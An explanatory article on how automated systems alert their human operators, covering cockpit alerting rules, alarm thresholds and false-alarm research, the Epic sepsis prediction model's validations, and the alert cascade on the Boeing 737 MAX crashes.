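# How automation tells its operators that it is uncertain, degraded or failing

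## What an alert from automation has to achieve

Automation is equipment or software that does a task a person would otherwise do. An autopilot holds an aircraft on course, a cruise control keeps a car at a chosen speed, and an image classifier sorts X-rays for a radiologist. Most of these systems still have a human operator, who supervises them and deals with whatever they cannot handle. The operator can only deal with a problem after learning that it exists. An alert is any signal meant to draw the operator's attention to a problem, such as a light, a tone, a spoken phrase, a shaking control column or a line of text. A failure that produces no alert is called a silent failure.

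Much of the published knowledge about alerts comes from commercial aviation, where regulators prescribe how cockpit alerts must behave and investigators publish long reports on flights in which the alerts did not help.

### From fault to response

When, for example, ice blocks a sensor, an engine loses thrust, or the aircraft slows down too much, a monitor has to detect the condition before the system can alert the operator. A monitor is the part of a system that checks whether another part is working. It typically compares a measurement with a threshold that designers chose, and the system shows or sounds an alert when the measurement crosses that threshold. The operator then has to notice the alert, understand what it refers to, choose an action and still have time to carry it out.

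The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs in the United States, treats the technical half of alerting as a single function. Its guidance to manufacturers, *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), says that the success of an alert depends on the sensor, the condition that triggers it, the processing of the signal and the choice of light or sound. *The Role of Alerting System Failures in Loss of Control Accidents*, a NASA study (Mumaw, Haworth and Feary, 2019), divides the human half into five steps. The pilot has to orient to the change, understand it, identify the appropriate actions, prioritize them and execute them.

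A break at any link can leave the operator no better off than with no alert. For example, a low-airspeed alert should reach the crew well before the wing stalls. An aircraft that slows down has to raise its nose to keep the same lift, which increases the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Beyond a critical angle, the wing stalls and loses lift.

Mumaw and colleagues examined 28 accidents and serious incidents in which crews lost track of their aircraft's speed or orientation. In eleven of them, the crew did not become aware of low airspeed in time, and the aircraft stalled or came close to stalling. Six of these aircraft had no low-airspeed alert, including a Boeing 737-300 and two DHC-8 turboprops. An Airbus A320 had an alert that did not work. On three aircraft the alert was purely visual and the crew did not notice it, and on a Boeing 777 the alert came too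 late.

Two of these flights show the later breaks in detail. Turkish Airlines flight 1951 was approaching to land with a target speed of 144 knots. At 127 knots, a box on the airspeed display began to flash amber, but the crew had fallen behind on a checklist and missed it. The stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column when a stall is near, got their attention at 108 knots, but they failed to recover. On Asiana flight 214, the target was 137 knots and the alert began at 114. The pilot noticed it, but the aircraft was by then roughly 120 feet above the runway, and jet engines need time to build up thrust, so nothing the pilot did could have saved the landing. Mumaw and colleagues consider an alert this late equivalent to no alert.

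In 20 of the 28 events, the first failure came before the crew noticed an alert. In 13 of these there was no working alert in time, and in seven the crew did not detect the one they had. In two other events the crew misunderstood the alert, and in six they chose the wrong action. These counts show where failures tend to begin, but not how often alerts fail, because the study selected flights that had already gone wrong and no public data exist on the flights that crews saved.

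The alerts were missing partly because designers seem to have assumed that pilots would watch speed and bank angle closely enough not to need them. Certification may not have corrected this assumption. Mumaw writes in *Analysis of alerting system failures in commercial aviation accidents*, from his own experience of the process, that evaluations rely heavily on pilots' subjective opinions and give a lot of credit to the mere presence of an alert. Alerting had failed at some link in 42 of the 46 events he had analysed, a set that overlaps with the later one.

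### What the cockpit rule requires

In the United States, 14 CFR 25.1322 sets the requirements for alerts on large transport aircraft. The original 1977 version prescribed separate coloured lights, and the FAA did not amend it until 2010, by which time cockpits combined lights with sounds, vibration and text. The current text took effect in January 2011 and is set out in the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022). It requires alerts to give the crew the information they need to identify the abnormal condition and determine any appropriate action. Crews must be able to detect and understand alerts easily "under all foreseeable operating conditions", including when several occur at once. An alert must also stop when the condition no longer exists.

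An alert has to identify the condition that triggered it. On the Boeing 737, the alert for a loss of cabin pressure was for decades only a horn, which crews could confuse with the alert for a wrong take-off configuration. Boeing added a light to distinguish the two in 2011, after an accident in 2005. Text messages make the distinction easier. In its compilation of guidance, the US Department of Transportation (2013) recommends that each message name the system (such as HYD for hydraulics), the location (left or right) and the nature of the problem (FAIL, HOT or LOW).

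An alert can correctly identify a problem without making clear what the pilot should do about it. When an aircraft rolls too far to one side, many cockpits play a spoken "bank angle" alert. In four of the events that Mumaw and colleagues studied, the pilot then moved the controls the wrong way. Boeing has since developed an additional alert for rolls beyond 45 degrees, with spoken and visual cues that indicate which way to correct. For most system failures, the FAA expects the alert to lead the crew to the right checklist, except for alerts such as autopilot disconnect, where training already covers the response.

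The requirement about several alerts at once has proved hard to meet. After the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses. The board compared the crews' situation with that on Air France flight 447 in 2009.

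The rule also sorts alerts into three grades by urgency:

| Grade | What the condition requires of the crew | Colour | How the alert reaches them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediate awareness and immediate response | Red | At least two senses |
| Caution | Immediate awareness, response afterwards | Amber or yellow | At least two senses |
| Advisory | Awareness, and possibly a response afterwards | Any except red or green | Usually a visual message |

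An impending stall, an engine failure and a collision course with another aircraft call for warnings. Low airspeed, unreliable airspeed readings and excessive bank normally call for cautions, although a caution can precede a warning, as when low airspeed leads to a stall. Advisories cannot be green because green usually indicates a normal condition. Some warnings need a response so quickly that a general alarm followed by a text message would be too slow. The FAA recommends giving these a dedicated voice or tone, such as "pull up" when the ground is near, together with a visual signal in front of each pilot.

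Even a loud and specific warning can go unnoticed. In five of the 28 events, ground proximity alerts sounded for seven seconds or more while the pilot's control inputs kept the nose down. Mumaw and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the pilots' attention had narrowed so far that they did not hear the alert. The first officer saved one of these flights by pulling hard against the other pilot's inputs, and the aircraft recovered at 321 feet.

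Many airliners now flying also do not meet the current rule, because they were approved under earlier versions and an airliner can stay in service for 30 years or more. They may lack some of the alerts that a new design would need.

### Doubt, lost capability and the demand to take over

The grades rank conditions by how quickly the crew must react, but they don't identify the type of problem. An output may be uncertain, the automation may have lost a capability, or a person may have to take over. These conditions are easy to confuse, and each requires a different response from the operator.

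Doubt concerns a particular output, such as a figure, a position or a classification, that may be wrong even though the system is still running. The operator needs to know which output is in question, how serious the doubt is, and what independent evidence could settle it. They can then check the output or set it aside while the automation continues its other work. Cockpit displays have often conveyed this kind of doubt badly. When airspeed sensors fail, the displays can keep showing an invalid speed in the same way as a valid one, and some crews have lost control of the aircraft because they relied on it. Mumaw and colleagues recommend that suspect readings look different from sound ones, and suggest that it might make sense to show crews when sensors disagree.

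A loss of capability means that some function or protection has stopped while the rest of the system continues, a state known as a degraded mode. The operator needs to know what has stopped, what still works, which limits apply, and which tasks they now have to do themselves. If the autothrottle disconnects, for example, the autopilot may still hold the course, but the pilot has to manage engine thrust. One 737-300 in the NASA study gave only a visual alert of this, and the crew did not detect it. An internal failure should produce an alert only if it changes something for the operator. According to the FAA, the failure of one sensor among several may require no action from the crew, but the failure of a system's only sensor should produce an alert with the information they need to continue the flight and land safely.

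A demand to take over moves a task from the machine to a person at a definite moment. In automated road vehicles, this signal is the takeover request. The cockpit equivalent is the autopilot disconnect alert, which is classed as a warning, while the autothrottle disconnect alert is only a caution. The higher level makes sense for the autopilot, because nothing steers the aircraft after it disconnects until a pilot does. The operator needs an unmistakable signal and enough time. They also need to know the state of the system they are about to control, because their first movement of the controls may matter most. If the signal fails, the machine may stop doing the task without the person taking over. In the same study, a 737-800's autopilot disengaged, its alert did not work, and the crew did not realise they had to fly the aircraft.

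A single fault can call for all of these messages in turn. Suppose that mud slowly covers the camera of a self-steering car. At first the car's estimate of its position in the lane becomes uncertain, and the driver should check it against the markings on the road. Then the car disables automatic lane changes but goes on steering. Eventually it cannot steer, and the driver must take over. If one amber symbol stood for every stage, drivers could misread how serious the problem was and take the wheel too late or unnecessarily.

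### Systems that learn from data

In the cockpit examples, engineers could define a fault in advance, such as a speed below some value or a bank angle beyond 35 degrees. Developers of a learned system fit its behaviour to data instead of writing it out as rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) document *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* describes one common form, supervised learning, as using example pairs to learn a function that maps inputs to outputs. To build a runway detector, for instance, developers might collect thousands of aerial pictures, label the runways, and adjust the system until its answers match the labels. The finished detector contains no written definition of a runway or of a mistaken detection. An ordinary check can still catch some faults, such as a camera that stops sending pictures. But if the detector marks a stretch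 of motorway as a runway, the output has the same form as a correct one and crosses no limit that anyone wrote down. Many learned systems attach a confidence score to each output, meant as the chance that the output is right. The score's usefulness depends on calibration, which is how closely such scores match the share of outputs that are correct.

This is a problem for regulators as well as designers. Traditional certification starts from written requirements and checks the product against them. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, a 2025 paper, judges that framework unsuitable for systems built from data. EASA's guidance also concedes that it may not always be possible to open the "AI black box" far enough, in which case the remaining uncertainty is a safety risk that someone has to manage in another way. EASA has also written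 that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough.

European rules for these systems are still in draft. In November 2025 EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, and public comments closed in March 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency had not published its responses by September. In June it also widened its guidance to cover more advanced automation, including operations where the human user may be remote or absent.

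In aviation, an alert must make clear to the operator what is wrong and what to do, and it must stay intelligible when other alerts compete with it. Engineers meet this demanding standard with monitors, thresholds, urgency grades and checklists, most of which depend on someone having listed the faults beforehand. This leaves open how much of the method applies to a system whose faults nobody could list.

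## Where to set the threshold, and how operators respond to false alarms

A monitor's threshold determines how strong the evidence of a fault must be before the monitor alerts the operator. Designers can rarely avoid errors altogether, because a healthy system sometimes gives a strange reading and a failing one can look normal. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how to separate signals from noise, describes the errors that each threshold produces.

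### Hits, misses and false alarms

Each time a monitor checks for a fault, there are four possible outcomes. If there is a fault, an alert is a hit and silence is a miss. If there is no fault, an alert is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of faults that produce an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of fault-free checks that produce an alert.

*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a dissertation on how people work with unreliable aids, gives an example with 100 checks, 40 of which involve a fault. The aid alerts on 32 of the 40 faults and on 24 of the 60 fault-free checks, so its hit rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 40%. Of its 56 alerts, 32 are true, which gives the alert a predictive value of 57%. Operators need this figure most, because they see the alert before they know whether there is a fault.

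A monitor's hit rate and false-alarm rate depend on its threshold and on how far apart the readings from healthy and faulty systems lie, relative to their spread. The usual measure of this separation is d′ ("d prime"), which is 0 for a monitor that does no better than chance and about 5 for one that is nearly perfect. Lowering the threshold increases both rates, so to get more hits without more false alarms, designers need a better sensor or better processing of its signal.

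The threshold also affects how early an alert comes. In *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, Jones describes the trade-off for collision warnings in cars. An earlier warning gives the driver more time to respond, but it is more likely to be unnecessary, because the sensor was wrong or the hazard has since cleared. The low-airspeed alert on Asiana flight 214, by contrast, came too late.

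### Why most alerts about a rare fault are false

The predictive value depends on the base rate, which is how often the fault occurs among all the checks. Hits make up a share of all checks equal to the hit rate times the base rate. False alarms make up a share equal to the false-alarm rate times the remainder. Dividing the hits by all the alerts gives:

predictive value = (hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

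Suppose a monitor has a 99% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and 1 in 1,000 checks has a fault. In a million checks, it catches 990 of the 1,000 faults and raises 9,990 false alarms on the 999,000 fault-free checks. Its predictive value, the share of its alerts that are true, is therefore only about 9%. If 1 in 100 checks has a fault, the same monitor produces 9,900 hits and 9,900 false alarms in a million checks, and its predictive value is 50%.

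Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) applied this reasoning to cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Because collisions are so rare, the probability of one after any given alarm can be low even if the system has a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate. They concluded that only a small proportion of alarms will represent true collision scenarios.

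People find it hard to work out from percentages how likely a positive result is to be correct. In an experiment by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer that Schuler describes, 48 physicians estimated the chance that a patient with a positive test had the disease. They got the right answer in 10% of cases when they received probabilities, and in 46% when they received the same information as counts of patients.

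The base rate also makes laboratory studies harder to interpret, because they usually make faults much more common than they are in real work. If a fault occurred on 1 in 100 checks, the share of correct alarms from the aid in Schuler's example would fall from 57% to 2%.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

A low predictive value doesn't prove that the threshold is wrong, because a miss may do far more harm than a false alarm. Let p be the probability of a fault, given everything the monitor has measured. An alert has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm), since that is the chance that nothing is wrong multiplied by the cost of a needless response. Silence has an expected cost of p × C(miss). The alert is the cheaper option when p × C(miss) is greater than (1 − p) × C(false alarm), which rearranges to:

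p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 1/101, or just under 1%. The monitor should then alert the operator even when there is a 98% chance that nothing is wrong.

The 1% figure applies to the weakest evidence that triggers an alert. Many alerts rest on stronger evidence, so the predictive value of alerts overall is higher. The table below shows this for the monitor in the earlier example, over a million checks with 1,000 faults. It assumes that readings from healthy and faulty systems follow bell curves of equal width, which puts d′ at about 4.7, and that a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms.

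| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Misses | False alarms | Alerts that are true | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 1% | 10 | 9,990 | 9% | about 11,000 |
| Cheapest | 96.7% | 0.24% | 33 | 2,390 | 29% | about 5,700 |
| High | 94.1% | 0.1% | 59 | 999 | 49% | about 6,900 |

Even at the threshold that minimizes total cost, 71% of the alerts are false. Setting the threshold so that most alerts are true would increase both misses and total cost.

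The designer needs a reliable estimate of p to use the rule. If a monitor estimates the probability of a fault at 2% when it is really 0.02%, the rule will trigger many alerts that aren't worth issuing. For a learned system, p would have to come from its confidence score, which is suitable only if the score is well calibrated.

### Compliance and reliance

The calculation also assumes that the operator acts on every alert. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two responses to a warning system: compliance, which is acting when there is an alert, and reliance, which is not acting when there is none. Suppose a light warns a pilot of ice in the carburettor, which can make the engine fail. A pilot who complies deals with the ice when the light comes on, and one who relies on the light stops looking for other signs of ice while it is off. The distinction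 came from an earlier experiment, reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), in which participants made poor use of the warning system whether or not its information was valid.

False alarms should reduce compliance, and misses should reduce reliance. Dixon and Wickens tested this in 2006 with a simulated flight task in which participants also watched gauges for system failures. According to Schuler, there were ten failures, and the researchers set the aid to give either five false alarms or five misses. False alarms hurt performance on the gauges. When the aid missed failures, participants did worse on the other tasks, as one would expect if they were spending more time watching the gauges themselves.

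Later results were more mixed. In a 2007 experiment by Dixon and colleagues, misses affected only reliance, but false alarms affected both compliance and reliance. Participants whose aid was prone to false alarms did worse at a tracking task than those with no aid. Wickens and Colcombe warned in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, also from 2007, that frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore automated advice. Yet when they lowered an aid's threshold so that false alarms outnumbered misses four to one, student pilots did better than with equal numbers of each. Colcombe's dissertation on cockpit traffic displays found the opposite: aids with higher false-alarm rates led to worse tracking and less accurate working memory. Designers therefore can't assume that one kind of error is always worse for the operator.

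The tendency to ignore an alarm after too many false ones is called the cry-wolf effect, or in hospitals, alarm fatigue or alert fatigue. Manzey and colleagues studied it in 2014 with a simulated chemical plant. They varied how often faults occurred so that the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90%, while the alarm's ability to detect faults stayed the same. When participants had no way to check an alarm, most of them either responded to nearly every alarm or ignored nearly every one. The second pattern appeared only when half or fewer of the alarms were true.

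In the researchers' second experiment, participants ignored far fewer alarms when they could check whether an alarm was true, even when checking took more effort. But they began ignoring alarms again when their other task became more demanding. Letting operators check an alarm is therefore a weaker safeguard when they are busy, which they may well be once something has gone wrong.

Other people respond to alarms at roughly the rate at which alarms are true, which psychologists call probability matching. If 70% of alarms are true, someone who responds to 70% of them this way will be right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while someone who responds to every alarm will be right 70% of the time.

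Matching would be especially damaging with rare faults. In the table above, the monitor with the low threshold catches 99% of faults, but only 9% of its alerts are true. An operator who matched that figure by responding to 9% of alerts, with no way to tell which were true, would act on about 9 of every 100 faults. With the high threshold, the monitor catches only 94% of faults, but the same operator, again matching the share of alerts that are true, would act on about 46 of every 100. This is an extreme case, since many operators can check some alerts. But the threshold calculated to be best may not be best in use, because operators' responses change with the predictive value.

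Some false alarms also do more damage than others. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* distinguishes false alarms, which sound at random and make no sense to the driver, from unnecessary alarms, which sound in situations that the algorithm classifies as hazardous but the driver does not, and where the driver can see what set off the alarm.

### How reliable an aid has to be

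An operator may do better without an aid if its false alarms and misses are frequent enough. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon estimated the reliability at which an aid starts to help by pooling 35 comparisons of people working with and without an imperfect aid. They scored each comparison by whether the aid made performance significantly better or worse, then fitted a line relating the scores to the aid's reliability, the share of all checks it got right. The line crossed from harm to benefit at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

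Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the FAA, which was considering adding a tool called Conflict Probe to air traffic controllers' radar displays. The tool predicts, up to 20 minutes ahead, that two aircraft will come too close, and controllers generally thought it gave too many false or nuisance alerts. The researchers dropped several of the original studies because they lacked a proper comparison, added three others, and measured the size of each effect instead of only its statistical significance. Their crossover point was 65%, close to the original figure, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%.

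The evidence for any crossover was also thin. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and both came from the same research group and used very similar tasks. Rein and colleagues note that without those two studies, nobody could have calculated a crossover point.

Reliability is also a poor measure when faults are rare. If there is a fault on 1 in 1,000 checks, the monitor with a 99% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate is 99% reliable, but 91% of its alerts are false. A monitor that never raised an alert would be 99.9% reliable. Conflict Probe had the same problem. Its reliability was above the confidence interval for the crossover point when the researchers gave it credit for a large number of aircraft pairs that it had correctly left alone, and below the interval when they didn't. Many of those pairs were far enough apart that controllers would not normally have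 worried about them.

Two aids with the same reliability can affect performance very differently. In the 2007 experiment by Dixon and colleagues, both imperfect aids were 60% reliable. One caught every failure but gave a false alarm on 80% of the fault-free checks. The other gave no false alarms but caught only 20% of the failures. On the two measures that Rein and colleagues extracted, the aid that gave false alarms worsened performance by more than two standard deviations. The aid that missed failures worsened one measure by about one standard deviation and slightly improved the other.

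Rein and colleagues found no statistically reliable relationship between an aid's predictive value and its benefit. The 70% figure is best read as a rough summary of a few laboratory tasks, and designers can't use it to determine what share of alerts must be true.

### Alarms that show how likely a fault is

Designers can use several thresholds instead of one. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed this in 1988 and called the result "likelihood alarm displays". Weak evidence of a fault produces a low-level alert, and stronger evidence produces a higher-level one. The levels show how probable the fault is, unlike cockpit cautions and warnings, which rank conditions by how quickly the crew must respond.

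In an experiment by Sorkin and colleagues, participants tracked a target with a joystick while monitoring a display of four numbers for a signal. Some had an ordinary on/off alarm, and others had a likelihood alarm with four levels, which used either visual signals or speech. Sorkin's team concluded that likelihood alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks and don't necessarily add to the load. The support for this is limited because, according to Schuler, the four-level alarm beat the ordinary one only when the tracking task was hard, and the participants were six students who completed about 8,000 trials.

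Later experiments gave mixed results. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey note that alarms with three levels had outperformed on-off alarms with a low threshold, because people responded differently to each level and were better at telling true alerts from false ones. They suggest that a fourth level may add little, because users may simplify the task by treating the two lower levels as one and the two upper levels as another. In Colcombe's experiments, a third level did not offset the harm that a lower threshold did to pilots' other tasks. Fletcher and colleagues tested a visual likelihood alarm for spotting submarines on a simulated radar. It changed where people looked and how readily they reported a target, but did not make them better at telling targets from other objects.

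A designer can also tell people in advance how often the alerts are right. Whether this helps seems to depend on which figure they receive. Wang and colleagues gave participants an imperfect aid for telling friendly soldiers from enemies, and those who knew its predictive value relied on it more appropriately. Bagheri and Jamieson gave participants the hit rate instead and found no improvement. An operator who knows only the hit rate still has to combine it with the false-alarm rate and the base rate to judge an alert.

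Operators may not use even good information. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes an experiment in which a fairly accurate aid (d′ of 3) gave participants a judgement on every trial and showed how certain it was. The teams of person and aid still performed poorly and combined their information much less efficiently than pairs of people did.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals provide one of the largest practical tests of an alert based on machine learning. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for electronic health records, released a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from those records, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and staff receive an alert when the score crosses a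 threshold.

Wong, Otles and colleagues tested a proprietary sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalizations, 7% of which involved sepsis (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* gives the main results of a validation of that size: a hit rate (sensitivity) of 33%, a false-alarm rate of 17% and a predictive value of 12%. At these rates, the model would flag about 181 of every 1,000 hospitalizations. About 23 of those would involve sepsis, and the model would miss another 47 cases.

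The model scored a patient with sepsis above one without it 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Wong and colleagues called this substantially worse than Epic had reported. Part of the disagreement was about what counted as a correct prediction. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a team member as saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered imprecise.

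A predictive value of 12% would be acceptable if missing a case of sepsis were much worse than examining a patient unnecessarily. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) cites values from 5.8% to 54% for sepsis alerts in emergency departments, so 12% is also within the usual range. The more serious problem was that staff had to deal with so many false alarms while the model still missed two-thirds of the cases.

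In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

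| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Score used as threshold | False-alarm rate | Predictive value | Alerts per case within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% | 21 |

The new version was better than the old one at every site. At the same hit rate, the old version's predictive value was 7% to 14%. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organizations still used the old one.

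The table also shows why a hospital can't borrow another's threshold. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to alert staff at a score of 14 and Emory at 37. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that the score is not an absolute probability. To alert at a 5% risk of sepsis, for example, a hospital would first have to use its own records to find the score that corresponds to that risk.

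The results also depend on how alerts are counted. In a preprint covering 31,951 hospitalizations at three hospitals near Boston, Tuttle and colleagues ran the unadjusted second version without showing its scores to staff. They used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for initial evaluations. When they counted each hospitalization once, 14.5% of alerts were true, or about six false alarms for each true alert. They then checked for each hour of each stay whether sepsis followed within eight hours. By this count, only about 4% of alerts were true, or 24 false alarms for each true one. The second count is closer to what staff experience, since they see the alerts one at a time. At that ratio, responding to every alert makes sense only if a missed case does more than 24 times as much harm as a needless examination.

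These validations measured the model's predictions, not whether patients did better. Evidence from another system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, suggests that how quickly staff respond matters. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed the alert within three hours. Quick responses weren't randomly assigned, though, so other differences between the patients may explain some of the gap.

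Many hospitals try to limit alert fatigue by muting further alerts for a patient after the first one. Wong and colleagues estimated in their 2026 validation that an eight-hour mute would greatly reduce the number of alerts but leave their predictive value low. Tuttle and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute also lowered the model's ability to rank patients by risk from 62% to 53%, barely better than guessing. They think this probably happened because patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm early in their stay, and the mute then blocks the alert that would have come shortly before the sepsis began.

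## When one fault sets off many alerts

In an aircraft, a single fault can set off different alerts from several systems within seconds. Because the systems share data, a bad reading from one sensor can disturb the airspeed display, the stall warning and the flight controls together, and each raises an alert about its own part of the problem. The crew sees the effects and has to infer the cause, often while flying by hand.

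The threshold calculations don't fit such an alert cascade because they dealt with one monitor and one fault at a time. Five alerts may all rest on the same bad number, even though they look like five separate pieces of evidence.

### How one sensor misled the 737 MAX crews

The Boeing 737 has two small vanes, one on each side of the nose, that measure the angle of attack. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) explains that a faulty vane can corrupt the airspeed and altitude shown to the pilots and the data sent to the flight controls. In October 2018 and March 2019, two 737 MAX aircraft crashed after one vane on each gave readings that were far too high.

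The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was one of the systems that used the vanes. Boeing added this software because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail. As originally delivered, it activated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted and either vane's angle-of-attack reading was above a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer again. If a vane was stuck at a high reading, this could repeat indefinitely.

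The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the effects of the bad reading on the two flights that crashed and on the first aircraft's previous flight. The table shows what the crews saw and what each sign could indicate on its own.

| What used the bad reading | What the crew saw or felt | What it could suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Stall warning | The captain's control column shook | The wing is about to stall |
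| Airspeed calculation | The left airspeed was below the right, with an IAS DISAGREE alert | An airspeed sensor has failed |
| Altitude calculation | The left altitude was below the right, with an ALT DISAGREE alert | An altitude sensor has failed |
| MCAS | The nose went down repeatedly and the controls became heavy | The stabilizer motor is running away |

These signs required conflicting responses. A pilot who believes a stall warning lowers the nose, while one who believes the stabilizer is running away has to stop the nose from dropping. The aircraft also lacked a working alert for disagreement between the two vanes, which would have indicated the cause more directly.

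On Lion Air flight 610, the left vane read about 20 degrees higher than the right throughout the flight. The captain's column began to shake as the nose rose for take-off. The first officer asked an air traffic controller to confirm the aircraft's altitude and later its speed, presumably because he no longer trusted the displays. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew corrected this, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from operating. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few movements, and all 189 people on board died.

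A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight and landed it. After several nose-down movements, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, and the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer motor. When he reconnected it, the problem returned almost immediately, so he disconnected it again for the rest of the flight. The crew worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabilizer. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and about a warning light for the system that makes the control column feel heavier or lighter. He reported what the cockpit had shown him, none of which identified the vane.

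On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the left vane jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59 degrees above the right. The crew had the same alerts, along with a general caution light. After the second nose-down movement, they discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But the aircraft was still out of balance, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The flight recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests the motor was connected again. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down once more. All 157 people on board died.

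Between the two crashes, the FAA issued an emergency directive that added the symptoms of a bad angle-of-attack reading to the flight manual. The FAA told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. No cockpit message linked the symptoms to the bad reading, so crews had to recall the written guidance while the column was shaking and the nose was dropping.

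### What Boeing tested

Before the MAX entered service, Boeing considered that MCAS might move the stabilizer when it shouldn't, and tested how pilots responded in an engineering simulator. It created the failure by moving the simulated stabilizer at the speed and for the length of time that MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose go down.

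Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to see how pilots responded to the movement regardless of its cause, so it didn't simulate a bad vane. The test therefore left out the shaking column and the airspeed and altitude alerts that a bad vane would also have produced. The pilots on the three flights had several symptoms to interpret instead of the one clear symptom in the simulator.

Boeing's safety assessment relied on four assumptions about pilots, which it used for flight controls on all its models:

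- Pilots readily recognize an uncommanded movement and can counteract it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- Counteracting it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to relieve heavy controls, for example by trimming the aircraft.
- Trained crews follow the procedures they have memorized.

These assumptions were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance. For example, the flight test guidance was based on the assumption that a pilot would take "immediate action" to reduce heavy control forces, and that the forces would therefore not last.

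On this basis, Boeing rated an unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as a "major" hazard. The scale runs from minor through major and hazardous to catastrophic. A major hazard should be rare and may reduce control, remove a backup or increase the crew's workload. The rating determines how strict the requirements are for the equipment, procedures and training. In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and had pilots reassess the hazards in a simulator, but kept the rating.

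The NTSB pointed out that the three crews each responded differently, and that none of their responses matched the assumptions. Even the crew that landed safely did not go straight to the runaway stabilizer procedure.

Regulators had known about the problem since at least 1996, when an FAA team reported that the many secondary alerts that accompany a major failure can make it hard for a crew to find the primary one. The team also reported that pilots needed better diagnostic tools. In 2002, a joint FAA and industry study found that there was no method for estimating how likely pilots were to make an error with a particular design.

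In September 2019, the NTSB (2019) sent the FAA seven recommendations and asked for a response within 90 days.

| Number | What the board asked the FAA to do |
|---|---|
| A-19-10 | Make Boeing reconsider every 737 MAX hazard for which it had assumed an immediate and correct response, taking all possible alerts into account, and change the design, procedures or training where needed |
| A-19-11 | Require the same for all other large transport aircraft with US approval |
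| A-19-12 | Notify foreign regulators and encourage them to examine their own processes |
| A-19-13 | Develop methods to test assumptions about how pilots recognize and respond to failures |
| A-19-14 | Put these methods into its regulations and guidance, and re-examine the assumptions it allows |
| A-19-15 | Develop design standards for diagnostic tools that make failure indications clearer and put them in order of priority |
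| A-19-16 | Require such tools on large transport aircraft |

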